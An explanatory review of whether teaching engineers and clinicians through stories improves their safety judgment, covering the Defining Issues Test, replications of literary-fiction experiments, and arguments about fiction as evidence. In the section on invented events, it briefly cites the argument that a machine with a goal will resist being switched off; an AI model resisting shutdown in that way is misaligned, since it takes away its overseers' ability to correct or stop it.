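# Does teaching technologists through stories improve their safety judgment?

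## What story-based ethics teaching is and how its effects are measured

Story-based ethics teaching uses narratives to develop ethical or safety judgment. The narratives may be invented or true, and students may read, watch, write or act them out. The approach is most common in medical schools, though engineering and computing departments use it too, and some teachers hope it could help people who build artificial intelligence. Safety judgment here means noticing a hazard, estimating how likely and serious it is, and choosing a suitable response. Teachers hope that a doctor or programmer who has followed a failure through a story will recognise the next one sooner and handle it better.

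### The main forms

Narrative medicine trains clinicians to read closely, discuss and write stories of illness so that they attend better to patients. Hou, Chen and Guo (2026), in *Reimagining medical education*, credit the idea to the American physician Rita Charon. Tsevat, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Pilot Narrative Medicine Curriculum*, describe a one-hour workshop for groups of eight to sixteen trainee doctors in Los Angeles. Some groups read Donald Hall's poem "The Ship Pounding" and discussed its structure and language. They then had five minutes to write in the voice of a patient or a patient's relative, and volunteers read their pieces aloud.

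Film discussion works in much the same way, with a film in place of the poem. One elective for medical students met for an hour a week for twenty-four weeks, and at each meeting the class watched and discussed a film on a social issue. Its teachers wanted to cultivate caring and sensitivity to others, and they contrasted this approach with the usual lectures on principles such as autonomy and justice.

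In science fiction courses, computing students read stories and discuss the ethical problems they raise. One such story is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters live in separate underground cells and depend on one vast machine for everything. Design fiction works on a smaller scale, using a short invented story or artefact to show a possible technology in use and prompt discussion of its consequences. In 2015, for example, the design studio Near Future Laboratory and Swedish partners produced a mock IKEA catalogue of household goods for a future home full of connected devices.

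Accident narratives are true stories of failure. A standard example in computing is the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically blocked an overdose. In the new model, the manufacturer relied largely on software to prevent one, and one of the software's faults appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly. Students who study the case learn something about how real systems fail. A novelist can invent failures that don't resemble real ones, so it matters which kind of story a course uses.

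### Four claims inside one

The claim that stories improve safety judgment combines several claims, which are usually separated using a model by James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. In Rest's model, a moral act has four components. The person has to notice that a situation affects others (sensitivity), work out what they ought to do (judgment), care about doing it more than about competing goals (motivation), and carry it through (character). Pappas and Berne, in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, relabel these for engineers as ethical sensitivity, prescriptive reasoning, ethical motivation and ethical behaviour. They stress Rest's point that competence in one does not guarantee competence in another.

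Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, wrote a dilemma that shows how the components differ. Timmy, a senior software engineer at a cloud company, finds a critical bug that could expose customers' confidential data. The fix will take at least four hours, but Timmy has to officiate at a childhood friend's wedding in two, and nobody else knows about the bug. In real life, an engineer would first need the sensitivity to see that an odd piece of code could harm strangers. Weighing the customers against the friend takes judgment. Wanting to protect the customers when the wedding is more attractive takes motivation. Telephoning the friend and then working accurately for four hours takes the ability to carry out the decision.

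A course might improve any one of these without changing the others. The Therac-25 case could make programmers quicker to suspect safety checks that exist only in software, without changing how they argue about duties. A novel could change how they argue about duties without making them quicker to suspect such checks. Rest's model also doesn't explicitly include estimating probabilities, which is a gap for safety purposes. That skill fits best under sensitivity, which for Rest includes awareness of how one's actions affect others, but it also depends on technical knowledge.

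Moral reasoning is modestly linked to conduct. Pappas and Berne cite reviews in which measures of moral judgment explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance in moral behaviour, a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4. In their view, much of the rest is due to the workplace, where a junior engineer who keeps quiet has often made a sensible estimate of the consequences of speaking up. They also note that two nursing educators, Duckett and Ryden, proposed a fifth component, the interpersonal skill to put a moral decision into effect.

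### The Defining Issues Test

Most research has nevertheless focused on judgment. NASPA's *Why Use the Four Component Model to Examine Moral Character Development* attributes this partly to the Defining Issues Test, which makes moral reasoning easy to quantify. Rest and colleagues first published the test in 1974. It is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles, and it sorts reasons into three groups. Personal interest reasons (Stages 2 and 3) concern advantage, approval and good relations. Maintaining norms reasons (Stage 4) appeal to laws and established roles. Postconventional reasons (Stages 5 and 6) appeal to basic rights, fair procedures and shared ideals, which people can also use to judge the laws themselves.

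The respondent reads a short dilemma. In the best-known one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. The respondent says what Heinz should do, rates the importance of twelve considerations, and ranks the top four. The traditional score, called the P score, depends only on the ranking, so two people can score the same even if they disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug.

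*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) includes a worked example for one dilemma. The respondent chooses items 11, 7, 9 and 2, in that order, without knowing which stage each item represents. The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. For a single dilemma, the scorer multiplies the points by ten.

| Rank | Item | Stage | Score | Type of reason |
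|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 5 | 40 | Postconventional |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 30 | Maintaining norms |
| Third | 9 | 6 | 20 | Postconventional |
| Fourth | 2 | 3 | 10 | Personal interest |

The P score is 40 + 20 = 60. If the respondent had ranked the same four items with the two postconventional ones third and fourth, the score would have been 30.

The original test has six dilemmas. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) explain in *Alchemy and Beyond* that scorers convert the total points, out of a possible 60, to a percentage. The maximum is 95%, because some dilemmas have fewer than four postconventional items. The Heinz dilemma has three, so nobody can score above 90% on it. Random guessing would average 25% on that dilemma, because three of its twelve items are postconventional, and 33% on dilemmas with four.

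*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) reports mean P scores of 23.0 for ninth-graders, 28.7 for new college students, 33.7 for college seniors and 53.9 for graduate and professional students in an American sample. The ninth-graders' mean was below what random ranking would give, so a low score can reflect a preference for other kinds of reason rather than confusion.

A newer index, N2, also uses the ratings. It adds to the P score a measure of how much higher a respondent rates postconventional items than personal interest items, relative to the spread of their ratings. The idea came from data on a dental ethics course, where students had moved towards principled reasons and had also come to reject simplistic ones, and N2 rises with both changes.

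Kohlberg, who preferred long interviews, compared the project to alchemy because measuring moral development with a multiple-choice form seemed too good to be true. Rest's group replied that people have poor access to their own reasoning, and that interviewees tended to sound like the theorist interviewing them. Recognising a good argument is also easier than producing one, so a ranking task can pick up understanding that an interview misses. To guard against bluffing, the test includes items that sound lofty but mean nothing. One item in the 1999 revision is whether "the epitome of eating" is reconcilable with "the culpability of stealing". According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, respondents who endorse such items are probably trying to fake a high score.

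The test has had critics for decades. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, report that critics have called Kohlberg's theory sexist, culturally biased, philosophically naive, remote from everyday morality, and a political ideology presented as psychological development. They answer that the test is equally valid for men and women and that its scores predict opinions on public issues even after accounting for political attitude. They largely concede the point about everyday morality, writing that the theory is most useful for questions about the fairness of laws and institutions, and less so for how people treat one another face to face. Choi, Han and colleagues, in *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, add that the dilemmas are hypothetical, though scores correlate at least moderately with those from tests that use concrete situations in a particular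 setting, such as dentistry.

The test's biggest limitation for safety judgment is that it cannot measure whether people notice a problem, because it presents one that somebody else has already noticed, together with a list of things to consider. A high score also does not require any experience of acting on a decision. When Tanmay and colleagues gave a version of the test to GPT-4, a language model, it scored 55.68, within the range of graduate students. According to *The Defining Issues Test and the Four Component Model*, validated measures also exist for sensitivity and for carrying out decisions, but most studies measure only judgment.

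### Empathy scales and other self-reports

Medical educators more often measure empathy. The Jefferson Scale of Empathy, designed for health professionals and students, has twenty statements on topics such as the value of understanding a patient's feelings. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, so totals range from 20 to 140. Another common scale, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, includes questions about how readily people imagine themselves feeling what fictional characters feel. A literature course could raise scores on those questions without making students kinder to patients.

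All such scales are prone to self-report bias, because people misjudge themselves and adjust their answers towards what seems admirable. Teaching can make this worse, because students who have spent ten weeks hearing that good doctors are empathetic know which answers their teachers want.

Questionnaires that researchers write themselves are weaker still. After the Los Angeles workshop, the trainee doctors rated their current confidence and interest and, from memory, what these had been beforehand. The questionnaire had not been validated, there was no comparison group, and 66 of the 218 participants did not complete it. Tsevat and colleagues acknowledged that they had written the survey themselves. The design was reasonable for a pilot meant to find out whether trainee doctors would welcome the workshop, but it could not establish whether they became better at listening to patients.

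### Observed performance and real records

Observing people's behaviour avoids relying on what they believe about themselves. Medical schools hire actors, known as standardised patients, to play the same case for every student. An examiner or the actor then completes a checklist of behaviours, such as whether the student asked what the patient was worried about or explained the risk in plain words. The examiner should not know which students took the course. An equivalent for engineers would be to plant hazards in a design document and count how many each person finds. However, students know they are being observed, so a good result shows what they can do, which may differ from what they do at the end of a night shift.

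Records of real decisions come closest to measuring safety judgment. Hospitals have prescriptions, patient complaints and incident reports, while software companies have records of the concerns engineers raised before a release and the faults that reached customers. These records are hard to interpret because serious accidents are rare, so a small study may contain none, and because staffing, equipment and management also affect the numbers. Incident reports are especially hard to interpret, since a rise can mean either that more is going wrong or that staff have become better at noticing and reporting it.

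### Kirkpatrick's four levels

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, a specialist in workplace training, proposed ranking such evidence in four levels, and reviewers of medical education still use his ranking. The lowest level is reaction, which covers whether participants say they liked the training and found it useful. The second is learning, which means a change in knowledge, skill or attitude. The Defining Issues Test and the Jefferson scale belong at this level. Performance with an actor-patient usually does too, because it takes place under test conditions, although some reviewers place it higher. The third level is behaviour, which means what people do differently at work. The highest is results, which are the consequences for others, such as fewer injured patients or fewer harmful products.

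Moving up the levels requires transfer, which means using in one setting what was learned in another. Pappas and Berne measured students' intentions and responses to scenarios before and after their own engineering course. They describe these measures as indicators close to ethical action rather than evidence of professional conduct.

Kirkpatrick's levels rank how much an outcome matters, not how well a study was designed. A randomised trial with a questionnaire can be sound evidence of learning, while a fall in complaints at one hospital after a reading group started may have been caused by something else.

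### Effect sizes

Since studies use different scales, reviewers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size d is the taught group's average score minus the untaught group's, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Hedges' g adjusts d for small samples; with twenty people in each group, it is about 2 percent lower than d.

If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 percent of the taught group score above the untaught average, compared with 50 percent if the teaching had no effect. At a g of 0.14, the figure is about 56 percent. A randomly chosen taught student would outscore a randomly chosen untaught one about 64 percent of the time at a d of 0.5 and about 54 percent of the time at a g of 0.14.

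These effects correspond to small changes in Defining Issues Test scores. The standard deviation among graduate and professional students in the 1999 sample was about 13 points, so an effect of 0.5 is six or seven points. A student gains that much by ranking a postconventional item first in one of the six stories, if no such item was previously in the top four for that story. An effect of 0.14 is roughly the gain from moving one such item up one place in one story.

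### Why the comparison group matters

Measuring the effect of a course requires a comparison group, because students change even without the course. Many studies instead test students before and after a course and attribute the whole difference to the teaching. *DIT2* cites a review of a dozen studies in which students' scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and last years of college. A four-year humanities programme could therefore report a gain of that size even if it had added nothing. *DIT2* also cites a review of more than fifty studies of moral education, in which groups that discussed dilemmas gained 0.41 while comparison groups gained 0.09. The difference, 0.32, is a better estimate of the discussions' effect.

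A comparison group can mislead if its members differ from the taught group at the start. Students who sign up for an elective on film and ethics probably care more about the subject than those who choose something else, and may score higher before the first screening. Testing everyone beforehand helps account for this self-selection, but the volunteers may also have been readier to change. Random assignment avoids self-selection by letting chance decide who takes the course. Any differences between the groups are then accidental and tend to shrink as the groups grow. Bias can return, however, if bored or unconvinced students drop out of the taught group before the final test.

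If one group spends ten hours on novels and the comparison group gets no ethics teaching, a difference between them may come mostly from the ten hours of attention to ethics rather than from the novels. To isolate the story's effect, researchers have to give the comparison group the same content for the same length of time in a plainer form, such as a lecture or a written list of hazards.

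## Why stories might sharpen or distort judgment

A trial that compares a story with a plain list of hazards is worth running only if the story might do something the list cannot. Philosophers and teachers have suggested that a novel might train a reader's attention to other people. They also suggest that a story might give practice at noticing a problem nobody has pointed out, let a class discuss a bitter subject calmly, or leave a memory that returns when a similar situation comes up. Critics answer that vivid stories also mislead, because people treat invented events as if they had happened and judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vague one.

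### Moral imagination

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has made the best-known case for novels as moral exercise. Nussbaum (1990) argues in *Love's Knowledge* that emotion is part of ethical understanding and that the perception of particular people and situations has a certain priority in ethics. Much of her argument rests on Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*. Its heroine, Maggie Verver, realises that her husband and her father's wife are lovers. She has to judge what each of the others knows and feels from a tone of voice or the way someone sits in a dark room.

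James's character Maggie has "no ethics manual telling her what is salient and what is not" (Nussbaum, 2003, *Literature and Ethical Theory*). Readers who work through James's dense sentences also have to judge what is salient. Nussbaum therefore counts the reading itself as moral activity, and hopes that readers will be as attentive in their own lives, where self-interest makes it harder. Teachers often call this capacity moral imagination, the ability to picture how a situation looks to the people in it and what an action would do to them. An engineer with more of it might think of the night nurse who will have to silence forty false alarms.

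Nussbaum limits her claims to a few novels she loves and others like them, and she thinks literature needs ethical theory as a partner. She also accepts that a committed utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on welfare, has no independent reason to look for ethical understanding in James. She describes an activity that happens during reading, and close reading of James cannot show whether it carries over to a design meeting.

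Gregory Currie's *Cracks in the glass* disputes an earlier step in the argument. Currie, a philosopher at the University of York, imagines a ski instructor who teaches from an animated cartoon. A film of a champion would record details the instructor had never noticed, but the cartoon contains only what the instructor believes about skiing or what looked good on the screen. Novelists are in the cartoonist's position when they describe the finer workings of the mind, and Currie sees little reason to think they understand these better than anyone else.

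Currie's test case also comes from *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie's father manages to give her the freedom she deserves after picturing her as a sea creature floating in bright water, and Nussbaum treats the image as a moral achievement. Currie doubts that picturing a daughter this way helps anyone treat her well. He thinks readers miss the gap between the image and good treatment because the passage moves them and they mistake its force for truth.

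Currie adds that people check claims less carefully when little depends on them, as is usual with fiction. He cites an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who gave people an account of a crime that included false statements, printed in red, that made the crime look worse. Readers knew the red text was false, yet those who also had to search for digits while reading recommended longer prison terms. Psychologists have also found that readers pick up false facts from stories. Currie suspects that a difficult literary style distracts readers much as the digits did, though he offers no experiment to show this and calls his arguments "a rag bag". He also exempts simpler stories, since readers don't need subtle psychology to learn from a novel that a concentration camp would be horrible.

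In safety teaching, the risk that fiction misleads readers matters most when a story shows how things fail. A mistaken account of how infusion pumps or software teams go wrong would do more damage than a mistaken account of a heroine's inner life, and a novelist has no special reason to get it right. Accident narratives are more reliable because investigators work from records, although they too choose what to include and write knowing how it ended. Class discussion also offers some protection, because students who spend an hour picking a story apart are not reading in the relaxed state that worries Currie.

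### Practice at spotting the problem

Computing teachers tend to make a more practical argument. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Report*, describe teaching computing ethics through science fiction at six universities. They accept that case studies are useful because everyone starts from the same facts. But whoever wrote the case has already framed the problem, so students skip one of the hardest parts of ethics, noticing that there is a problem. The Defining Issues Test has the same limitation. In a good story, a character runs into the problem while busy with other plans and worries, as people do at work.

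Ken Liu's short story "Here-and-Now" is a good example. A boy called Aaron uses an app on which strangers anonymously offer small bounties for information. He enjoys collecting the bounties and guessing why people want the information. He does not consider whether he should answer a request until one concerns a car whose number plate he recognises as his father's. Readers of a case study on the same subject would probably know from its title that the issue was privacy.

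The argument assumes that a story leaves readers to find the problem themselves, which is only partly true. Writers of short stories include details for a reason, whereas a dangerous line in a large program is hard to find because almost every other line is harmless. Students in an ethics class also know to look for an ethical problem. The textbook that Burton and colleagues use supplies each story with an introduction and reflection questions that tie it to ethical theories. A teacher could hold the questions back until the class has discussed the story, and some practice at noticing problems is presumably better than none.

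A harder objection is that true material can also come without labels. A teacher could hand out the early reports about the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the order they arrived, leave out the eventual diagnosis, and ask what is going on. Burton and colleagues quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that what philosophers offer in place of literature "will not be life, but bad literature". That is a fair complaint about the thin invented cases in many textbooks, but it does not apply to real records. The argument therefore supports teaching with any unlabelled material, and fiction is one convenient source.

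### Distance from charged topics

Burton and colleagues also value stories because they can move a familiar conflict to an unfamiliar world, where students have no side to defend. Many students arrive with firm opinions on warfare, elections or the limits of public speech, and a direct discussion may never get past those opinions. Students who would split along party lines over the removal of political posts might agree about censorship in a colony on another planet, and then have to explain why Earth is different.

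This works only if the opinions students leave behind are mostly prejudice, but some of them are knowledge. A nurse who is angry about understaffing may understand the hazard better than anyone else in the class, and a story set on a spaceship gives her less chance to say so. A teacher can deal with this by returning to the real case afterwards, which is necessary anyway because agreement about an imaginary colony is of little use by itself. Distance also has the drawback Currie describes. Readers with nothing at stake argue less defensively, but they may also check less carefully whether the story's account of the technology is true.

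### Analogy

People reason by analogy when they remember a story and apply its solution to a new situation with the same structure. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested this with a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A beam strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue it passes through, and a weaker beam will harm neither. Before trying the puzzle, participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress where several roads meet but cannot send the whole army down one of them. The general sends small groups down different roads so that they arrive together. The matching solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

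In a typical experiment, about 75 percent of participants reached this solution after the researchers told them to use the story. Without the hint, people often failed to make the connection, even though they had just read the story. In one of Gick and Holyoak's later experiments, 40 percent of those who had read the story solved the puzzle without a hint. In another, reading the story did not measurably help when six minutes and a change of setting separated it from the puzzle. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the original comparison and again found that the hint made a significant difference. She likens the task to remembering to carry out an intention, where people may know what they meant to do and still not think of it at the right moment.

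This is a serious difficulty for story-based teaching. A programmer who read about the Therac-25 as a student would have to think of it years later, without a hint, while reviewing something that looks nothing like a radiotherapy machine. One possible remedy is to teach several stories that share a structure. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that comparing examples may give people a general rule that they can apply more successfully than the examples themselves, and they set out to find the limits of this benefit. Another remedy is to build the hint into the work. For example, reviewers could have to name, on the design review form, the known accident that the new system most resembles.

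An unfamiliar setting helps a class discuss a topic calmly, but the less a story resembles the students' future workplace, the less likely they are to remember it there. A teacher who wants both calm discussion and later recall probably needs two stories, or one story and a long conversation about what it has in common with the students' future jobs.

### Invented events as evidence

If a story does come to mind at work, it may be the wrong one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained of this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). More than half the time he raised the subject of AI, the first response was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Nobody he spoke to believed the films were prophecies. But when he said "suppose we build a very smart AI", people asked, as if citing a historical case,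 whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

Films are poor historical cases because their makers choose events to entertain. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Such an extinction may be far more probable than a heroic victory over robot soldiers, but it would be dull to watch. Even a conscientious author has to choose one version of events. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. Nobody could write a novel that way, so readers see one definite future instead of the range of possible futures an honest forecaster would give.

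Yudkowsky also explains the problem in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Picking out a scenario as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might take 100 bits. Someone who had gathered 98 of them would have narrowed the field to four possibilities and could sensibly ask whether this one was true. A person who starts with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" is asking without having gathered that evidence. The discussion then never reaches the futures that no screenwriter thought of, which he considers the worst effect of all.

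Yudkowsky's evidence is a set of conversations, including one in which he caught himself defending a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as though the character had been a real person. He does not measure how often people treat fiction as evidence or how much it changes their estimates. Some who mention *The Terminator* may be using it as shorthand for an argument they could give in full, such as that a machine with a goal will resist being switched off. They are making the mistake only if they have no argument apart from the film. Yudkowsky also allows that an author's choices can be some evidence of what the author expects. That evidence might deserve more than a little weight when a former reactor operator writes a thriller.

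The computer engineer Wei Dai gives the most useful reply in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010). Dai agrees that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight, often a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner would already have thought of it, but people have limited time and imagination. On this view, a story can properly add a hazard to a list, but the estimate of its likelihood has to come from elsewhere. One reader replied that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of the future, because a storyteller is asking a different question. *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) offers another defense of fiction, arguing that people can learn from their own reactions to events that never happened.

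Dai's distinction is hard to keep to because a reader meets the hypothesis together with a vivid picture of it, and the picture affects the reader's estimate.

### Detail and probability

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) measured that effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They started from the conjunction rule of probability, under which two events can never be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all. People who rank the combination as more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

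In one of the experiments, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 estimated the probability of events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Students answered a similar pair of questions about a flood in which more than a thousand people drown. The figures below are geometric means, a kind of average that reduces the effect of a few very high answers.

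| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Sharp price rise and 30% fall: 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Students | Flood somewhere in North America: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causing a flood: 3.1% | 1.4 |

The forecasters who read only about a suspension of relations expected it in 14 of 10,000 possible versions of 1983. Those who also read about an invasion of Poland expected both events in 47. Each of those 47 versions includes a suspension, so the first group's number should have been at least 47, and higher if relations could break down for other reasons. If the invasion accounted for half of all suspensions, the right number would be 94, nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

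Tversky and Kahneman think the error arises because it is easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1 percent chance, and a break in relations a 47 percent chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is then 0.47 percent, but someone who does not multiply has the much larger 47 percent in mind, and it pulls the estimate up. Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students thought it more likely that a smuggler had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee, although the second statement covers every possible motive.

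The forecasting result can also be read in favour of stories. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of Poland reminded one group of a way in which relations could break down. The other group may not have thought of it and so guessed too low. The experiment shows that the two sets of estimates are inconsistent, but not which set was closer to the truth. If 0.14 percent was the mistake, the added detail did what Dai hopes fiction will do.

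That explanation fails when the same person sees both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. The list included breathlessness, which is typical of the condition, and partial paralysis, which is very untypical. In direct comparisons on this and similar problems, an average of 91 percent of answers ranked the untypical symptom together with a typical one above the untypical symptom alone. Nearly all the doctors who were asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, so that misreading does not explain the result.

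Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, and they warn that the results do not show how common it is elsewhere. They also found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduced it. In a question about men's ages and heart attacks, 65 percent of students made the error when they estimated percentages, and 25 percent did when they estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group. The figure was 11 percent when they also estimated first how many of the men were over 55. A teacher could do the same after a story by asking how many of 100 similar projects would fail in any way, and how many of those would fail in the way the story describes. Yudkowsky recommends a similar habit in *Burdensome Details*, where he asks how the writer of an arms-race scenario knows that the country will be China.

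Stories can also make people underestimate danger. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios make outcomes seem more likely when they follow from a chain of likely steps, while a careful plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. If a machine has fifty independent faults, each with a 1 percent chance of causing an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is about 40 percent. A story about any one fault would sound far-fetched, and a reader who rightly dismissed each story could wrongly conclude that the machine was safe.

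### What each mechanism predicts

Each mechanism implies a different result in a trial that gives one group a story and another group the same facts in plain form.

| Mechanism | What the story group should do differently |
|---|---|
| Moral imagination | Name more of the people a decision affects, and describe their situation more accurately, in cases unlike the story |
| Practice at spotting problems | Find more hazards in unlabelled material, with little advantage once someone has pointed the hazard out |
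| Emotional distance | Give more reasons against their own side on a charged topic, and still do so when discussion returns to the real case |
| Analogy | Solve more problems with the same structure as the story, especially after a reminder or after comparing several stories |
| Emotion mistaken for truth | Accept more of the story's false claims, above all when the story is moving |
| Invented events as evidence | Cite the plot as a precedent, and list fewer hazards of kinds the story left out |
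| Added detail | Rate the story's exact scenario as likelier than the broader outcome that includes it, unless they count cases |

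## Laboratory experiments on fiction and moral thinking

In the laboratory, psychologists have mostly tested whether people who have just read fiction are better at working out what others think and feel, which is a simpler idea than the mechanisms above. They call this ability theory of mind, or mentalizing. Safety judgment requires much more than this, but an engineer who cannot picture a confused operator will overlook some hazards, so a reliable improvement would be useful. The best-known result dates from 2013, and later estimates of the effect are considerably smaller.

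### The 2013 report

In *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (2013), the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported five experiments in which people read a short text and then took tests of how well they understood others. They proposed that literary fiction improves this understanding because it leaves much of a character's inner life for the reader to work out, while popular fiction tends to offer consistent, predictable characters. Nobody has a good measure of how literary a text is, so Kidd and Castano used works by award-winning or canonical writers as their literary texts, and bestsellers or selections from an anthology of popular fiction as their popular ones.

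The main test was Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Test-takers see 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and, for each one, pick which of four words describes the person's state of mind. For one photograph, the choices are irritated, comforting, bored and playful, and the right answer is playful.

*A point to reading*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, describes five experiments. In the first, 86 people read either literary fiction or non-fiction, and the literary readers recognised more emotions. The other four compared literary with popular fiction, and the literary readers again recognised emotions better. Two of these also had a group that read nothing, which did about as well as the popular fiction group. Results on understanding beliefs were less consistent. A task about false beliefs showed no effect in either experiment that used it. In the largest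 experiment, with 356 people, literary readers had a small advantage on the easier items of another task and none on the harder ones.

One of the popular stories in the largest experiment was "Space Jockey" by the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. So even if the result had held up, it would have given a computing teacher no reason to expect that reading Heinlein would improve students' mind-reading.

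Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018) also pointed out warning signs in the statistics in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If an effect is real, very small p-values should turn up more often than ones just under the threshold. The figures for Kidd and Castano's four comparisons of literary with popular fiction correspond to p-values of about 0.058, 0.048, 0.040 and 0.014. Results can bunch around 0.05 like this when researchers try several analyses and report the ones that work, though four results are too few to prove that this happened. Van Kuijk and colleagues concluded that the evidence was inadequate and called for the experiment to be repeated with more people.

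### The replications

Several groups have tried to reproduce the finding that reading a short passage of literary fiction improves theory of mind. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero et al., 2016) combined the work of three research groups, which randomly assigned 792 people to literary fiction, popular fiction, non-fiction or no reading. Literary fiction had no significant advantage over any of the others. *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?* (Samur, Tops and Koole, 2017) reported four experiments with 1,006 people in all, using the same literary texts and test as the original study, and found no effect in any of them. The Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 prominent studies, also failed to reproduce the result with more than 700 people.

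FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists four failures, one mixed result and one success. In the successful replication, van Kuijk and colleagues kept 393 people in their analysis. Those who read literary fiction scored 1.46 points higher on the 36-point eyes test than those who read popular fiction, slightly more than the 1.25-point difference in the original experiment.

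That success is less certain than it looks, because one of the four failures is an earlier analysis of the same experiment. In 2015 the Dutch group excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page, to remove people who had not read properly, and found no advantage. In 2018 they followed Kidd and Castano and excluded only people who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. With that rule and some smaller differences, the advantage appeared. A page held about 1,200 words, so a person who finished one in under 30 seconds was not reading it. Van Kuijk and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter rule is arguably the better one.

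Kidd and Castano have disputed some of the failed replications, objecting among other things that Panero's group had kept data from people who did not read the texts. When they reanalysed the data with their own exclusions, readers of literary fiction scored higher than readers of popular fiction. Panero's group replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves…* that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern of results.

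Kidd and Castano (2019), in *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind*, also ran three preregistered experiments of their own, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. One succeeded, and they judged the other two to be uninformative failures because the results neither confirmed the effect nor showed that it was too small for the original experiment to have detected. They also measured how much weight readers gave to a person's intentions when judging an act, which is closer to moral reasoning than the eyes test is. On this measure, one experiment found the expected effect, one found none, and one found the opposite.

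Van Kuijk and colleagues combined six comparisons from the original paper and the replications and found an average advantage of 0.79 points for literary fiction. The 95% interval ran from slightly below zero to 1.66, so the data were compatible with no effect and with one as large as the original. The result is also uncertain because test scores depend heavily on vocabulary, and literary prose may simply get readers thinking about fine differences between words.

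### Seventy experiments combined

The dispute over one experiment matters less now that many others exist. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combined 371 effects from 70 randomised experiments, in which about 5,600 people read fiction and 5,500 did something else. The average effect was g = 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.21, which would put about 56 percent of the fiction readers above the comparison group's average.

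| Outcome | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 106 | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Mentalizing | 80 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Judgments of other social groups | 52 | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| Knowledge | 44 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Moral thinking | 79 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Other thinking | 9 | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.57 |

Only the intervals for empathy and mentalizing exclude zero. But the differences between the outcomes were not significant, so these results don't show that fiction has less effect on moral thinking than on the other two. The true average for moral thinking could be zero or as high as the figure for empathy. Some of the moral tests were also rather remote from professional ethics. In one, people judge how permissible an act is when someone intended harm but caused none, or caused harm by accident. Another measures how quickly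 people pair a concept with moral or immoral words.

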